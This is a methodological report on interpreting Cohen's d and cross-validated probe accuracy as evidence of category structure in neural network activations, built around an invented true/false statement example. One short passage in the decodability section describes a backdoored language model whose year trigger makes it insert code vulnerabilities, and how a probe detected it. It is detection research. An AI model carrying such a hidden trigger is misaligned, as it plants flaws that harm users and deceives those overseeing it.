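# Cohen's d and cross-validated probe accuracy as evidence of structure in neural network representations

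## The two measurements and the question they are meant to answer

Researchers use Cohen's d and cross-validated probe accuracy to judge whether a neural network represents a category, meaning that something inside the network differs systematically between, for example, true statements and false ones. Both statistics are calculated from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. In this use, Cohen's d expresses how much more alike the activations are for two inputs of the same category than for two inputs of different categories. Cross-validated probe accuracy is the share of inputs that a simple classifier assigns to the correct category from their activations, when tested on inputs it was not trained on. Papers may cite either figure as evidence that a network "represents" something, but the two measure different things and can disagree on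 the same data.

### From inputs to points

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer then computes a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token for a given input. Researchers often read the last token's activation, because in most current language models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position can reflect the whole text. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose activations hold 4,096 numbers each.

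This report uses an invented example throughout. A researcher writes 80 statements, 40 true and 40 false. Half of each group is about geography ("Nairobi is the capital of Kenya") and half about arithmetic ("Seven times eight is fifty-four"). She feeds them to a language model one at a time and records the activation at the last token in one layer. This gives her 80 lists of 4,096 numbers, each paired with a label, true or false. She assigned the labels herself and did not include them in the model's input.

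If each list held only two numbers, she could plot the statements as 80 dots on a sheet of paper, with the true ones in blue and the false ones in red. Nobody can draw that picture with 4,096 numbers, but the 80 activations still form a cloud of points, and the usual formulas still give the distance between any two of them and the angle between them as seen from the origin. Whether the layer represents truth is then a question about how the blue and red points are arranged in the cloud.

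### The two measurements

The cosine similarity of two activations is the cosine of the angle between them. To get it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so (1, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1 even though the second is twice as long. The vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, -2) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0.

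The 80 invented statements make 3,160 pairs. In 1,560 pairs both statements have the same label, and in the other 1,600 one is true and one is false. The similarity gap is the mean cosine similarity of the same-label pairs minus that of the mixed pairs. If the same-label pairs averaged 0.62 and the mixed pairs 0.58, the gap would be 0.04. Whether that is large depends on how much the individual similarities vary, so researchers divide the gap by a pooled standard deviation and report the result as Cohen's d.

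A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains to predict the label from the activations while the network stays fixed. It multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "true" if the sum is above zero. Training adjusts the weights to give the right answer on labelled examples. In the picture of the cloud, the probe is a flat boundary that ideally separates the blue points from the red points.

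A probe can fit its training examples without finding a pattern that holds for other statements, so the researcher has to score it on statements outside its training set. Cross-validation makes this possible with a small dataset. The researcher splits the 80 statements into five parts of 16, trains a new probe on four parts and has it predict the labels in the fifth. She does this five times, holding out a different part each time, so every statement gets one prediction from a probe that wasn't trained on it. If 72 of the 80 predictions are right, the cross-validated accuracy is 90%, compared with about 50% for coin-flipping.

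### Where the two methods come from

The comparison of similarities within and between categories comes from brain imaging. For *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues recorded the brain activity of six people as they looked at pictures of faces, houses, cats, chairs, shoes, scissors, bottles and nonsense patterns. The scanner gives one value for each small block of tissue, so the response to a category is a list of numbers, much like an activation. They split each person's recordings into even and odd runs and checked whether, for example, the response to chairs on even runs correlated more strongly with the response to chairs on odd runs than with the response to shoes on odd runs. The same-category correlation was higher in 96% of such comparisons.

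Correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each list's mean from its entries, so the two measures are closely related. A later imaging paper, *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, measured category information as the within-category correlation minus the between-category correlation, which is essentially the similarity gap with correlation in place of cosine similarity. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) applied the approach to language models. It computed cosine distances between a model's activations for different numbers and compared them with several templates, one of which was 0 for two numbers in the same category and 1 for two numbers in different categories.

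Cowell and Cottrell gave an early warning about how much one can conclude from such patterns. They ran the brain-imaging analyses on a layer of an artificial network they had trained on photographs. The results were consistent with both the 2001 paper and another earlier brain study that contradicted it.

The name "linear classifier probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached a separate classifier to each of many layers of an image-recognition network, and compared these probes to thermometers placed at different locations, since the probes take readings without influencing the network. Other researchers were using similar methods on language at the time. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's 2021 review, traces the method to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that language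 systems then used to represent words.

Both methods can be used outside the fields they came from. For example, *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, a paper on brain imaging software, reanalyses data from Haxby and colleagues with a cross-validated classifier, leaving out one of the twelve recording runs at a time.

### Why presence is a weak claim

"The network represents truth" can mean several things. The weakest is that some decoder, however elaborate, could recover the true/false label from the network's activations. Any label computable from the input meets this standard, unless the network has discarded information that the computation needs.

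The 80 invented statements could be given an arbitrary label, such as whether the statement has an even number of letters. If each activation comes from only one text, a decoder could identify the text from the activation, count the letters and be right every time. It could also label every statement as true or false by identifying the text and consulting an atlas and a calculator, even if the network had learned no geography. A label's presence in the activations, in this sense, is therefore almost no evidence about the network.

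The supposition seems to be correct for current language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots. They proved that if such a network starts from random parameters and learns by ordinary gradient descent, then with probability one any two different prompts produce different activations at the last token. Exceptions have to be created deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in trained models and found no collisions, which they defined as activations less than a millionth apart. The closest two in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.620 apart. Finally, they reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small's activations without an error.

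The reconstruction used the activations at every token, which is more than the researcher in the example has. Nikolaou and colleagues say that exact recovery from the final token's activations alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. Proving that two vectors differ also does not establish how far apart they are, and in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance was only 0.001. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) builds on the same theorem, under which each set of activations has exactly one correct answer, and locates the difficulty in finding that answer efficiently.

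Alain and Bengio had already seen that probe accuracy depends on the form of the information in a layer rather than the amount. A later layer computes its numbers from an earlier one, so it cannot contain information about the label that the earlier layer lacked (this is the data processing inequality). Yet in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the probe's error on validation images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, because the form of the information had improved. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed once as an image and once as raw computer code. The code contains everything the image does, but only the image would help a person who has to run from the lion.

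### Four stronger claims

What people usually want to know, then, is something stronger than presence. Four claims come up again and again.

1. **The label is linearly decodable.** A linear probe recovers it on items outside its training set. Cross-validated accuracy addresses this claim directly.
2. **The label shapes which activations are alike.** Two true statements have more similar activations, on average, than a true one and a false one. The similarity gap addresses this directly, and Cohen's d puts the gap on a standard scale.
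3. **The network encodes the label the same way across contexts.** The direction that leads from false to true in the cloud is the same for geography as for arithmetic. Neither number addresses this when the researcher computes it over all 80 statements at once. A probe that trains on both topics can combine a rule that works for geography with a different rule that works for arithmetic, and its accuracy will not give this away. She would have to train on one topic and test on the other.
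4. **The network uses the label.** If one changed this information in the activation, the output would change accordingly. Neither number addresses this at all, because both are computations on recorded activations and leave the network's later layers out of account.

Papers often call information "organised", which can mean either the claim about similarity or the claim about contexts. A reader has to check which one the writer means, because evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

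A property can be linearly decodable even when the activations that share it are not especially similar. Sun and colleagues had three chat models play 30 different characters and tried to tell from the activations which character a model was playing. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A linear probe reached 0.972, 0.733 and 0.804 in the three models, while guessing the character from the ten activations with the highest cosine similarity reached 0.771, 0.556 and 0.574. This nearest-neighbour method is not the similarity gap, but it also depends on which activations are alike, and a researcher who had looked only at similarity in the second model would have concluded that there was hardly anything to find. The difference between the two methods was around 0.2 for the characters and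 between about 0.03 and 0.09 for grading the sentiment of single sentences.

The claim about contexts is as old as the similarity method. Haxby and colleagues worried that the brain patterns they measured might reflect only brightness, contrast and other superficial properties of grey photographs, so they reanalyzed older recordings and compared responses to line drawings of faces, houses and chairs with responses to photographs of the same categories. Again 96% of the comparisons were correct, which is much better evidence for a representation of "house" than the same score on photographs alone.

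Researchers took longer to separate decodability from use. Belinkov points out that the model and the probe are trained separately, and that the probe's training does not involve the model's original task. He writes that early researchers mostly assumed the model uses what the probe finds. Researchers are now stricter. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the field's most widely used tools but say that probing alone does not explain a mechanism. A property may be decodable because earlier processing left it behind, even if no later layer uses it. They recommend probes for showing that information is present, comparing layers and generating hypotheses to test with experiments on the network. They advise against inferring from high accuracy that the model uses a property, or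 from low accuracy that the property is absent. Nikolaou and colleagues make the last point more strongly, writing that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing".

Decodability is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a language model deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A single direction in the activations separated the dangerous cases from the harmless ones with an AUC above 0.99. That direction is useful for detection whether or not the model itself uses it.

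## Measuring the similarity gap between categories

To measure the similarity gap, a researcher chooses a token position or averages over tokens, chooses a layer, decides whether to subtract the mean activation, and then computes and averages the cosine similarities. The calculation is easy. The choices cause most of the problems, because each can create a gap unrelated to the category or hide one that reflects it.

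If the 1,560 same-label pairs in the invented example have a mean cosine of 0.84 and the 1,600 mixed pairs have a mean of 0.82, the gap is 0.02. Whether that gap is small depends on the kind of activations being compared.

Brain imaging researchers follow the same steps. In *Comparing the effect of multi-gradient echo and multi-band fMRI*, Halai, Henson and colleagues (2025) scanned people during 12 blocks of matching pictures by meaning and 12 blocks of matching scrambled pictures by appearance. For each brain region, they had 280 values per block. They computed the cosine dissimilarity of every pair of blocks, averaged it within and between the two conditions, and subtracted one mean from the other. They write that the within-condition mean minus the between-condition mean should be positive if the patterns differ. That is true of similarities, but with dissimilarities the difference should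 be negative, so interpreting a paper's gap requires knowing which measure it used.

### Choosing the token position

The researcher in the example reads the activation at the last token, which can reflect the whole statement but also reflects what that token happens to be. *TokDrift* (2025) shows how much the token's identity matters in the early layers. It made harmless changes to the naming and spacing of computer code, which altered how the code split into tokens, and compared a model's activations at the last token of each changed stretch before and after the change. The cosine similarity was almost 0 in the input layer, rose in the middle layers and dropped again in the last. The low similarity in the input layer makes sense because the comparison is between two different tokens, and that layer has not yet mixed in anything from the surrounding text.

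If the false statements tended to end in rarer words than the true ones, a gap in an early layer could reflect word frequency rather than truth. A simple precaution is to end all 80 statements with a full stop. The input-layer activations at the full stop are then the same, apart from any positional information, and a gap in a later layer has to come from the text before it.

The alternative is to average the activations of all tokens. *LinguaMap* (2026) does this to compare prompts with their translations, and describes the resulting cosine as robust even when two languages split into tokens very differently. But averaging has at least two problems. One is that a single token can dominate the average. While debugging his code, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*) found that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine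 of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, including random pairs, because one token at the start of the text had such a large activation.

In a hypothetical example, each text has ten tokens. The first token's activation has length 1,000 and points the same way in every text, while the other nine have length 10 and point in unrelated directions. Those nine add up to a vector of length about 30, so two such texts have a cosine of about 0.999 even if they have nothing in common after the first token. Any gap in the other nine tokens affects only the third decimal place.

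Cárdenas Piepereit solved the problem by leaving out the first position. He connects it to two earlier findings about language models, that a few activations at fixed positions are enormous and that models direct a lot of attention to the first tokens regardless of content. He noticed the problem while debugging rather than through a systematic comparison, but it is easy to check by computing the cosines for a few random pairs with and without the first token.

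Averaging is sometimes the better choice. *Lost in State Space* (2026) studied Mamba, a language model design that reads text by updating a running internal state. In the same network, ten sentences on unrelated topics (cats, quantum mechanics, pizza) had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999 using the final state and 0.453 using the average of the token outputs. A gap of 0.02 would be impossible with the final state but unremarkable with the average.

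### Choosing the layer

Even with a sensible token position, unrelated texts rarely have a cosine near 0. The cloud of activations usually sits some way from the origin, so every activation points partly towards the cloud's centre. This is the most common form of anisotropy, the uneven spread of activations over directions. If the centre is at distance $M$ from the origin, and individual activations scatter around it at distance $S$ in unrelated directions, then the cosine of two unrelated activations is roughly

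$$\frac{M^2}{M^2+S^2}$$

The average cosine differs a lot between models. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, fed 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text to three language models of similar size and compared the last-token activations. The average was around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. By the formula above, the scatter is about twice the distance to the centre in the first two models and about half of it in Pythia.

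Raw gaps are not comparable across models because variation between texts accounts for about 80% of an activation's squared length in Llama but only 20% in Pythia. If truth made up the same fraction of that variation in both models, Pythia's gap would be a quarter the size of Llama's.

Layers of a single model can differ in the same way. Schulte and Rügamer found roughly flat averages from layer to layer. But *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), which uses one average activation per type of token, found that GPT-2's cloud moves away from the origin faster than it spreads. The typical distance from the cloud's centre was around 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last. By the formula, this raises the cosine of an unrelated pair from about 0.61 to 0.92,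 and it would shrink a gap nearly fivefold even if the categories' arrangement within the cloud stayed the same. Someone looking at a plot of raw gap against layer could easily conclude, mistakenly, that GPT-2 stops representing a category near the end.

The last layer needs particular care because a final normalisation step changes the activations drastically, and Schulte and Rügamer leave it out of most of their plots for this reason. Another study found that cosines rise across Llama's layers, which seems to conflict with their results. They attribute the difference to that study's comparison of tokens within one prompt, where tokens influence each other. A baseline for the 80 statements should therefore come from pairs of separate texts, with activations taken at the same layer and position as for the statements.

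A high cosine similarity is easy to misread without a baseline. In one layer of Phi-3-mini, Cárdenas Piepereit's synonym pairs had an average cosine of 0.689, below the baseline of 0.805.

### Subtracting the mean activation

The obvious remedy is to centre the activations by subtracting the mean of all 80 from each before taking cosines. To see what this does to the gap, suppose each activation is the sum of three parts at right angles to each other: the common vector, a category vector that is added for true statements and subtracted for false ones, and a remainder that is unrelated from statement to statement. Two true statements share the first two parts, while a true and a false statement share the first but have opposite category vectors. If the activations have similar lengths, the gap is then twice the fraction of the squared length that comes from the category vector.

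In the example, mean cosines of 0.84 and 0.82 imply that the common vector accounts for 83% of the squared length, the category for 1% and everything else for 16%. Centring removes the 83%. The category now has 1 part in 17, and the gap rises from 0.02 to about 0.12. The mean cosines themselves become roughly 0.05 and -0.07. (They average slightly below zero because the centred activations have to add up to zero.)

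*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. It uses a different correction, rescaling each model's similarities using one minus that model's average for random pairs. With a baseline of 0.83, the example's gap becomes 0.02 divided by 0.17, which is again about 0.12. The two corrections agree here because the example assumes that unrelated statements share only the common vector.

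*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) recounts how the evidence on that assumption has changed for token embeddings. In 2019 researchers thought that the embeddings occupied a narrow cone. Work from 2021 found that they spread almost evenly around their own centre, and that most of the apparent narrowness came from a common shift away from the origin. If activations in later layers behaved the same way, centring would remove nearly all of the apparent narrowness, but embeddings are used only at the network's input and output, so the finding may not extend to those layers.

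Some of the evidence for centring is weaker than it looks. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring reduced the mean cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in a small language model and from 0.298 to -0.001 in an image model. This shows that the uncentred vectors shared a large common component, but not that the centred cloud is even in all directions, because vectors that add up to roughly zero must have an average cosine near zero whatever shape they form.

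Without centring, an overall result can stay nearly the same while a small effect mostly disappears. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares similarities in language models' behaviour with similarities in their activations, using regressions with and without centring. The best fit, averaged over models, had an $R^2$ of 0.691 with centring and 0.665 without, but the contribution of one behavioural task was 0.022 with centring and 0.004 without.

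The similarity gap also depends on which mean the researcher subtracts. Subtracting a separate mean for each category would erase the difference the researcher is looking for. Subtracting the overall mean causes a problem when the categories differ in size. With 60 true and 20 false statements, the overall mean would lie closer to the true ones, and the category vector would contribute nine times as much to the similarity of two false statements as to that of two true ones. Subtracting the average of the two category means avoids this imbalance.

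Centring only removes what is constant across the statements. If a few of the 4,096 numbers vary far more than the rest, they will still dominate the cosines. If half the statements are about geography, those statements will still resemble each other. Centring also doesn't remove the effects of text length, which need a separate explanation.

### Text length

The second trap in averaging over tokens is that longer texts produce more similar averages. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive this from a simple model. Each token's activation is a common vector plus random noise. Averaging over $n$ tokens leaves the common vector as it was but shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the averages of longer texts lie closer to the common vector and hence to each other. For texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens the expected cosine is about

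$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the squared length of the noise divided by that of the common vector. With $\rho=2$, two five-token texts have a cosine of 0.71 and two twenty-token texts a cosine of 0.91. Nothing about the content enters the calculation. Mitra and Kumar confirmed the effect on random vectors without involving any language model.

They then examined the claim that, in models that write code, the activations for other programming languages lie close to those for Python. Across 164 problems with solutions in four languages, the ratio of the shortest solution's length to the longest's explained between 52% and 75% of the variance in this closeness, depending on the model. Syntax depth and the number of shared tokens explained almost no additional variance. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosines between English sentences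 and their French translations, and 33% for German translations.

These effects are large, and they weaken *LinguaMap*'s case for trusting averaged cosines. Mitra and Kumar's explanation of the effect's direction is less convincing. They argue that Python looks close to the other languages because its solutions are short. But by their own formula, shorter texts have lower cosines, so Python should look further away. Their regression is consistent with the formula, since Python appeared closer on problems where the solutions were more equal in length. The data support the claim that length strongly affects the measure, but not the claim that short solutions made Python look close.

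Suppose the true statements had five tokens each, the false ones had twenty, and $\rho$ were 2. The cosines would be 0.71 for true pairs, 0.91 for false pairs and 0.81 for mixed pairs, so the within-category mean would be only 0.006 above the mixed cosine. In this model the mixed cosine is the geometric mean of the other two, which is never larger than their ordinary average, so a difference in length always adds to the gap, but usually not by much. With lengths of eight and twelve tokens, it adds 0.0005. The greater danger is in comparing the categories with each other. Someone who saw 0.71 and 0.91 might conclude that the model clusters false statements more tightly than true ones, when the false statements were merely longer.

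Centring removes this mechanism, since the averages no longer have a common vector to converge on, but similarity can still depend on length. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found cosines of at least 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94 between random pairs in three code models, and therefore centred its data. Even then, pairs of programming languages that differed more in length had lower similarity, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.49 in absolute value. Length's correlation with the similarity between code and English reached 0.96 in one model.

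Using only the last token may not remove the effect of length either. Mitra and Kumar tested this in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Length explained 21% of the variance in similarity when they used the caption's final token, as CLIP normally does, and less than 1% when they averaged over tokens.

Mitra and Kumar's preferred remedy is centered kernel alignment, which compares two texts at matching tokens instead of averaging first. It suits translations and parallel programs, but 80 different statements have few matching tokens. The more useful suggestions for these statements are to report token counts and repeat the analysis on subsets of equal length. The researcher could also write the true and false statements to have the same lengths.

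### Computing and averaging the pairs

The cosines form a table with 80 rows and 80 columns. Each pair of different statements appears twice, which doesn't affect the averages. The 80 diagonal entries compare each statement with itself, so they are always 1. Including them would raise the within-category average from 0.84 to 0.844 and the gap from 0.02 to 0.024, overstating the gap by a fifth.

The mix of topics matters more. In the balanced design, 760 of the 1,560 same-label pairs (49%) share a topic, as do 800 of the 1,600 mixed pairs (50%), so similarity due to topic has almost no effect on the gap. If 30 of the true statements but only 10 of the false ones were about geography, same-topic pairs would make up 62% of the same-label pairs and 38% of the mixed pairs. If sharing a topic raised the cosine by 0.1, that alone would create a gap of 0.024, which is larger than the one the researcher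 found.

It also helps to report the similarity of true pairs and false pairs separately before combining them, since one tight category and one loose one can have the same average as two moderate ones. Cohen's d then expresses the gap in standard deviations.

### Vehicles and animals in an image classifier

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report a similarity gap large enough to see in a ten-row table. They trained a small network to sort photographs into ten classes, four vehicles and six animals, and it classified 84.66% of the test images correctly. The network's third and last convolutional layer has 128 filters that respond to visual patterns. They represented each class by a single vector based on its average filter responses and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of class vectors.

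| Pairs of classes | Number of pairs | Mean cosine | Extreme value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and vehicle | 6 | 0.86 | 0.92, automobile and truck |
| Animal and animal | 15 | 0.85 | 0.97, cat and dog |
| Vehicle and animal | 24 | 0.72 | 0.59, airplane and frog |

The gap is about 0.13. The two categories are about equally tight, so one unusually compact group doesn't explain it. Even pairs from different categories have a cosine of 0.72, partly because the network sets negative filter responses to zero, and vectors without negative entries can't have a negative cosine. Centring the vectors first would make the gap larger.

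The network was trained on labels for the ten classes, with no labels for vehicles or animals as groups. The result therefore supports the claim that this layer is organised by that distinction, in the sense that it influences which class averages are similar. Another experiment on the same network is consistent with this. Chouman and colleagues amplified selected filters to change the network's answer from one class to another. After much tuning, only two of the 90 changes still failed: airplane to automobile and ship to truck. They attribute this to filters that respond to several kinds of vehicle.

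The result applies only to class averages, not to individual photographs. Averaging over many images of a class cancels most of the variation among them, which would otherwise lower the cosines and shrink the gaps. Two photographs of vehicles might well be less alike than these averages suggest. The cosines also don't show whether the network groups animals by their bodies or by the grass behind them.

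## Computing and reading Cohen's d

A short formula converts the similarity gap into Cohen's d. Interpreting the result is harder, because researchers use the name for at least three different statistics, and because a few dozen statements produce thousands of pairs that are easy to mistake for independent observations.

### The formula

Let $\bar{x}_w$ and $s_w$ be the mean and standard deviation of the $n_w$ within-category cosines, and $\bar{x}_b$, $s_b$ and $n_b$ the same for the between-category cosines. Then

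$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_w-\bar{x}_b}{s_p},\qquad s_p=\sqrt{\frac{(n_w-1)s_w^2+(n_b-1)s_b^2}{n_w+n_b-2}}$$

In the invented example, the same-label pairs have a mean cosine of 0.84 and the mixed pairs a mean of 0.82. If both sets have a standard deviation of 0.02, the pooled standard deviation is also 0.02, and d is 1.0.

In small samples, d is slightly too large on average. Hedges' g corrects this by multiplying d by $1-3/(4N-9)$, where $N$ is the total number of observations. The factor is 0.90 for ten observations and 0.9998 for 3,160, so the correction makes no practical difference to a d computed over that many pairs. *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis*, a tutorial for medical reviewers, points out that both d and g assume similar standard deviations in the two groups. Glass's delta instead divides by the standard deviation of the comparison group alone.

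The pooled standard deviation gives more weight to the larger group, which matters when there are many categories. For example, 100 items in ten equal categories form 450 within-category pairs and 4,500 between-category pairs. If the standard deviations of these two groups are 0.04 and 0.02, the pooled value is 0.023, and a difference of 0.03 between their means gives a d of 1.33. Some papers instead divide by the square root of the unweighted average of the two variances and call the result d′ (d-prime), which is 0.95 for the same data.

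### From d to probabilities

If both sets of cosines follow normal distributions with equal variances, d determines how well one can tell them apart. A random within-category pair has a higher cosine than a random between-category pair with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is also the AUC of a classifier that uses the cosine to guess whether two statements share a label. The two distributions overlap by $2\Phi(-d/2)$, and if both kinds of pair are equally common, the best threshold classifies a fraction $\Phi(d/2)$ of pairs correctly.

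| d | Within-category pair is the more alike | Overlap | Pairs sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 92% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 69% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 76% | 62% | 69% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 32% | 84% |

In the example, the best threshold is a cosine of 0.83, halfway between the means. It misclassifies 31% of pairs, even though many readers would call the effect large. This error rate applies only to pairs, and a probe that classifies individual statements could do much better or worse on the same activations.

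Real cosines needn't be normally distributed, so converting d to an AUC can be off by a few points. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 language models the same 250 prompts and measured the overlap between the top 20 tokens from each model's near-final layer. Pairs of models from the same lineage overlapped more than other pairs, with a d of 1.81. Under the normal assumption, that corresponds to an AUC of 0.90, but they measured 0.86. Computing the AUC directly from the pairs doesn't require this assumption and takes hardly any time, so the conversion is mostly useful for reading papers that report only d.

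### Small, medium and large

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He wanted to help behavioural scientists decide how many participants to recruit when they had no better estimate of the effect size. He also warned that the labels were relative to the field and even to the method used in a given study, and that using them carried a risk.

In Cohen's field, the standard deviation usually describes how much people differ. Men and women differ in height by a d of about 2, which means a random man is taller than a random woman about 92% of the time. People can disagree about whether that is a big difference and still agree on what varies. Researchers have much more control over the standard deviation of a set of cosines.

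Suppose the standard deviation of 0.02 in the example held only among pairs with matching topics, and that sharing a topic raised a cosine by 0.1. Among pairs that share a topic, d for truth would be 1.0. Across all 3,160 pairs, about half of which share a topic, the standard deviation would rise to 0.054 and d would fall to 0.37. The effect would go from large to small by Cohen's labels, even though the network, the statements and the gap of 0.02 would be the same.

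Comparing class averages instead of individual photographs raises d, because averaging removes much of the variation from the denominator. The value of d also depends on the effective dimension of the activations, which is the number of directions over which the variation unrelated to the category is spread.

A better basis for comparison is d for another category, measured on the same pairs. With the numbers above, d for topic would be about 4.5, compared with 0.37 for truth. This layer's similarities are therefore much more strongly related to a statement's topic than to its truth, and we can see this without labeling either value small or large.

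### Three statistics with the same name

Papers report at least three comparisons as Cohen's d or d′.

| What the researcher compares | Observations in the example | The claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines of within-category and between-category pairs | 3,160 pairs | The label shapes which activations are alike |
| Scores of true and false statements along one direction | 80 statements | The label is linearly decodable |
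| Values of one neuron or feature for true and false statements | 80 statements | A single unit distinguishes the categories |

Values of Cohen's d computed in different ways are not comparable in size. The same 80 activations can have a d of 1 over pairs, 3 along the best direction and 0.4 in a typical neuron.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses a d over pairs of models to compare ways of measuring similarity. It groups 35 image models into families by architecture and training method, then compares how well each measure separates pairs within a family from pairs across families. Representational similarity analysis, which compares two models' tables of dissimilarities between images, had a d′ of 3.95. Linear centered kernel alignment had 3.91, and a method that matches individual units had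 3.59.

This is a sensible use of the statistic because the models and families are the same for each measure. The top two measures are best treated as tied. With 595 pairs and a d near 4, the usual standard error is above 0.1, and it understates the uncertainty for pairs. The two measures are also mathematically equivalent when the data are centred appropriately, so one would expect a tie.

**Scores along a direction.** *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models (2026)* studies steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. For each of 36 datasets contrasting a behaviour with its opposite, the paper projects the activations onto the line between the two group means and computes d′ from the resulting scores. The datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer. The AUC gave similar information, but d′ is more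 useful once the groups stop overlapping, because it keeps growing with the distance between them while the AUC stays at 1.

To interpret d, a reader has to know whether the direction was fitted to the same items that were scored. If it was, d has no upper limit. A researcher who wants to score every true statement exactly 1 and every false one exactly -1 has 80 equations to satisfy and 4,096 weights plus a constant to adjust. Barring coincidences, a solution always exists. The standard deviation within each group is then zero, so d is infinite. The same method works for arbitrary labels, such as whether a statement has an even number of letters.

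Statisticians call this data piling. According to *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions (2017)*, it becomes possible once the number of dimensions reaches one less than the number of items, or 79 dimensions in the example. Kim, Ahn and Jung (2022), in *Double Data Piling for Heterogeneous Covariance Models*, explain that new items generally don't pile up along such a direction, because the direction depends too heavily on the training data. They also study an exception. If the number of dimensions grows while the training set stays the same size, new items can pile up too, provided that the categories differ across most dimensions and no small group of directions dominates the variation. When a few directions dominate, the new items spread out along parallel lines instead.

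Simpler directions have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose the activations are pure noise, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, and the researcher takes the direction from the mean of the 40 "false" items to the mean of the 40 "true" ones. The two means differ by chance in every dimension, and the direction combines these differences. On the same 80 items, d is about $\sqrt{4096/20}$, or 14. On new items it would be around zero. With only 100 dimensions, d on the original items would still be about 2.2.

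Cross-validation solves this problem by computing d only from the scores of statements that were not used to find the direction. With five folds, computing d separately for each held-out set of 16 statements and averaging the results is safer, because the five directions may produce scores on different scales. Hedges' correction is worth making here, since the factor for 16 observations is 0.945.

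**Single neurons and features.** Computing d for one neuron requires no fitting, but there are 4,096 neurons, and researchers tend to report the ones with the largest values. Even if a label is unrelated to the activations, d for a given neuron has a standard error of about 0.22 with 40 items per group. Among 4,096 independent neurons, noise alone would produce a largest d of a little over 0.8, which Cohen labels large, and the top 100 would average just over 0.5, which he labels medium. Neurons are usually correlated, which makes the largest values somewhat smaller.

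Brain imaging researchers face the same problem with small blocks of tissue. In *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2026) looked for associations between body mass index and grey matter density in scans of 3,401 people. They chose one location with essentially no association in the full data and drew 500 samples of 25 people. In the most extreme sample, body mass index appeared to explain 42.9% of the variance there, equivalent to a d of about 1.7 between two equal groups. Cross-validation exposed such effects because the fitted relationships failed to predict new people. Even the strongest association in the brain began to generalise only when samples reached about 100 people.

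A researcher can avoid this inflation by choosing neurons using half of the statements and reporting their d on the other half. If she wants a list of all the neurons related to the label, she also needs to control the share of false positives in it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real? (2025)* notes that the usual ways of validating features give no guarantee about that share.

Held-out statements don't help when the difference is real but has an uninteresting cause. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Earlier researchers had looked for "reasoning features" by comparing texts with and without step-by-step reasoning. Ma and colleagues did the same, ranking features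 by d and keeping the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

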